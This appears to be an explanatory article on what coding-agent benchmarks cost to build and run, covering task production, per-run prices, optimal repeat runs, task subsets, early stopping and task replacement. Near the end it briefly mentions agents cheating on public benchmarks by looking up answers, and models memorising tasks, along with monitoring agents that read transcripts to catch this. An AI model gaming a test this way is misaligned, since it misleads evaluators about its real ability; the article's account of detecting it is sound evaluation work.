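Some of the work never reaches the benchmark. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them. If a benchmark keeps half the tasks its authors finish, the cost per kept task is double the cost of producing one. Vrdoljak and colleagues require draft reviews, which help limit this waste.

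Their 100 tasks come from 87 projects, so nearly every task needs its own environment. Trial runs cost less because five attempts per task make 500 runs, each limited to 100 steps instead of the 1,000 allowed in the final evaluation. But trials become expensive when a benchmark starts from thousands of machine-generated candidates. BOBA's trials with Claude Opus 4.8 alone took 119,368 runs.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

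Kim's check of DeepSWE's reference solutions cost less than a dollar, so running it weekly for a year would cost less than $52. By contrast, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour at $100 an hour, they would cost $143,000.

Automatic checks can't replace review by engineers, but it makes sense to run them after every change and send a task to engineers only once it passes.

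### Running the agents

Vals AI, an independent evaluator, published the cost per task in its archived SWE-bench Verified results, last updated in September 2026. These models all used the same minimal harness:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost of 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | $2.05 | $1,025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | $645 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | $575 |
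| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 | $50 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | $0.02 | $10 |

The harness affects the price too. GPT-5.5 cost $1.36 per task with the minimal harness and $0.65 with OpenAI's own Codex, though it scored six points lower with Codex. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) reports a cost of $760 for all 500 tasks, or $1.52 per task, with a third harness, OpenHands.

SWE-bench Verified's tasks are small by current standards. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports the average cost per task in its Coding Agent Index, which combines three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.10 and GPT-5.5 cost $4.82, both at high effort settings, while Composer 2.5 Fast cost $0.44.

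Very long tasks cost much more to run. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to reimplement gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 tasks, each run five times for up to 20 hours per run, so evaluating one model could take 3,400 hours. At the hourly cost of the gotree run, that would come to about $61,000.

Most of this money goes to the model's provider, since containers are cheap. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median container running time ranged from 36 minutes for GPT-6 Astra to 100 minutes for Qwen 3.8 Max. Multiplying each model's median by its number of runs gives roughly 3,600 hours for the 3,495 scored runs. At an assumed $0.10 an hour for a container with about two processor cores, the total would be about $360. This leaves out the 84 excluded runs that reached a step or output limit, which were probably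 among the most expensive.

Published costs also depend on how the evaluator accounts for discounts. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed. Artificial Analysis calculates costs using the discounts typical for each model, not those applied on the day of the test.

### How many runs to pay for

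Let *N* be the number of tasks and *A* the cost of producing one finished task, including review, its environment and trial runs. If *M* models each attempt every task *k* times at a price of *r* per run, the whole benchmark costs

total = *N*(*A* + *Mkr*).

More runs per task make each score steadier but leave less money for tasks. Let *B* be the between-task variance and *W* the within-task variance, so that SE² = (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*N*. A fixed budget *T* pays for *N* = *T*/(*A* + *Mkr*) tasks, and substituting this gives

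SE² = (*B* + *W*/*k*)(*A* + *Mkr*)/*T*.

Multiplied out, the top of the fraction is *BA* + *WMr* + *BMrk* + *WA*/*k*. Only the last two terms depend on *k*. Their sum is smallest when *BMr* = *WA*/*k*², so the best number of runs is

*k* = √((*W*/*B*) × *A*/(*Mr*)).

Extra runs are worth paying for when tasks are expensive to build or an agent's results vary a lot between attempts, but not when runs are expensive or there are many models to test.

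For Claude Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE, *W* is about 185 and *B* about 538. Suppose a task costs $2,000 and a run costs $10, though neither price is a published figure. With seven models, *k* = √(0.344 × 28.6) = 3.1, so it is best to run each model three times on each task. A hundred tasks would then cost $221,000, of which only $21,000 pays for runs.

With the same variances, other prices give very different answers:

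| Case | *A* | *M* | *r* | Formula gives | Runs to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $2,000 | 7 | $10 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 40 hours per task at $100 an hour | $4,000 | 7 | $10 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Cheap runs, as on SWE-bench Verified | $2,000 | 7 | $1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| More models | $2,000 | 30 | $10 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cheap, machine-made tasks | $50 | 7 | $10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Very long runs | $2,000 | 7 | $250 | 0.6 | 1 |

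*M* should include the models that people will test later, which an author can only guess. The variances also differ between models, so the same calculation gives an optimum of one run per task for GPT-6 Astra, whose results vary little, and five for Claude Fable 5.1.

For a fixed budget, the number of runs per task has little effect on the margin of error. At the base-case prices, $235,000 buys five runs on each of 100 tasks or three runs on each of 106, and the margin of error for Opus is about 4.7 points in both cases. One run on each of 113 tasks gives a margin of 5.0 points. At least two runs per task are still worth paying for, because a single run can't show how much an agent's results vary on the same task.

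### Running only some of the tasks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. Across seven benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the ranking of agents nearly the same. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, it left 21 tasks and saved a median of $94.50 per agent. Using the hardest tasks instead worked very badly because most agents failed all of them.

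When Ndzomga predicted full-benchmark scores for agents with an unfamiliar harness, the predictions were much less accurate, but the best selection methods still ranked about 90% of pairs correctly. The method needs full-benchmark results from five to ten agents to start, and from closer to 15 to give stable results. After a large jump in capability, someone has to run the whole benchmark again and perhaps choose new tasks.

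In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) applied a stricter test of whether a subset of tasks is enough to tell which of two agents would score higher on the full set. Huang replayed completed results as if the evaluator had seen only some of the tasks. A subset counted as sufficient if it covered every project or subject area, gave the wrong answer at most 5% of the time in either direction, and left at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided.

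AppWorld, which tests how well agents use apps, needed only 15% of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for SWE-bench Lite even 95% wasn't enough. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the method made few mistakes only because it left 94% of the comparisons undecided.

These results are compatible with Ndzomga's. When agents' scores are widely spread, a ranking can look almost perfect even if some agents with similar scores are in the wrong order, whereas Huang counts every pair. When Huang asked only whether one agent led by more than ten points, 35% of SWE-bench Lite's tasks were enough. A subset is therefore useful for spotting large differences during development, but a poor way to rank agents with similar scores.

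Running the cheapest tasks first is particularly risky. On tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% of the full price but never covered all the subject areas properly. It also failed to show which agent was ahead in four of the five comparisons with a gap of more than five points.

### Stopping runs early

Ending a run once its outcome seems clear also saves money. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps checking its work. Their program, EarlyEval, learns from other agents' finished runs to predict at each step whether the current run will succeed. When a prediction's confidence is high enough, the program stops the run and records the prediction as the result.

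On SWE-bench Verified, a strict confidence threshold saved 26% of the steps and shifted each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. A looser one saved 63% but shifted scores by 4.1 points. The method saves fewer steps with an unfamiliar harness. On Terminal-Bench, it saved 25% when only the model was new but 18% when the harness was new, with a similar effect on scores.

A benchmark that grades behaviour should be careful with this method, because some of EarlyEval's predictions use the overlap between the agent's work and the reference solution, which could penalise an unusual but correct design. Removing all information about the reference solution reduced the saving only from 26.0% to 24.7% and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.9%. Even without that information, the recorded result is still a prediction about an untested patch.

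Early stopping also saves little on a handwritten benchmark. In the base case, cutting the cost of runs by 26% would save about $5,500 out of $221,000. Early stopping helps much more when a team tests the same agent dozens of times during development. Such a team can use predictions for everyday comparisons and finish every run before publishing a score.

### Generating tasks with models

Having models write the tasks reduces the largest cost. At an assumed $50 per task and one $10 run for each of seven models, $221,000 would pay for about 1,840 tasks instead of 100. If the variances stayed the same, the margin of error would fall from 4.8 points to 1.2.

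That margin doesn't include grading errors, and adding more tasks with the same faults doesn't reduce the effect of those errors. Even a benchmark of cheap tasks therefore needs a budget for people to check at least a random sample of verdicts.

### Public tasks or private ones

Publishing tasks lets other people find faults at their own expense, as Kim did with DeepSWE. Private tasks are harder for models to memorise, but the makers must pay for audits and either run every new model themselves or find someone they trust to do it. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, but Artificial Analysis runs them independently. This is a reasonable compromise, especially if the outside evaluator can also publish any faults it finds.

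Public tasks cost more to check for cheating when agents have internet access. For Terminal-Bench, whose tasks and solutions are public, Artificial Analysis has another agent read the full record of every passing attempt for signs of cheating, such as looking up the answer. FrontierCode needs similar checks even though its tasks are private, because the original projects' fixes are online.

ExpertCrowd-SWE has 24 public tasks, which outsiders can inspect, and 76 private ones. A model that does much better on the public tasks may have memorised them. But with so few public tasks, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points for Claude Opus 5.5, so only severe memorisation would be detectable.

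### Replacing tasks that models have solved

Even a sound benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all its tasks. Vals AI no longer runs new models on SWE-bench Verified, where seven models have scored at least 95%. Models can score this high even when some tasks are unfair. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. It may have remembered or guessed details that the requests left out.

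Evaluators now change benchmarks quickly. Artificial Analysis launched its Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with a version of SWE-Bench Pro, then switched to DeepSWE in June, FrontierCode 1.1 in October and FrontierCode 2.0 in November. Saturation may not explain every change, but each one shortens the period over which a benchmark's cost can be spread. If a benchmark costs $200,000 to write, that is $10,000 per month of use if it lasts 20 months and $40,000 if it lasts five.

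FrontierCode 2.0 came out less than five months after the original. If all 132 tasks were new, they took more than 5,280 hours to write. Cognition also published eight models' scores on both versions, which helps readers relate old results to new ones but requires paying for two sets of runs.

Replacing a fifth of the tasks at a time would spread the cost of writing new ones over time. But scores from different dates would then be based on different tasks, so the makers would have to run some older models on the new tasks. At the base-case prices, writing 20 new tasks would cost $40,000, and running seven models on them would cost $4,200.
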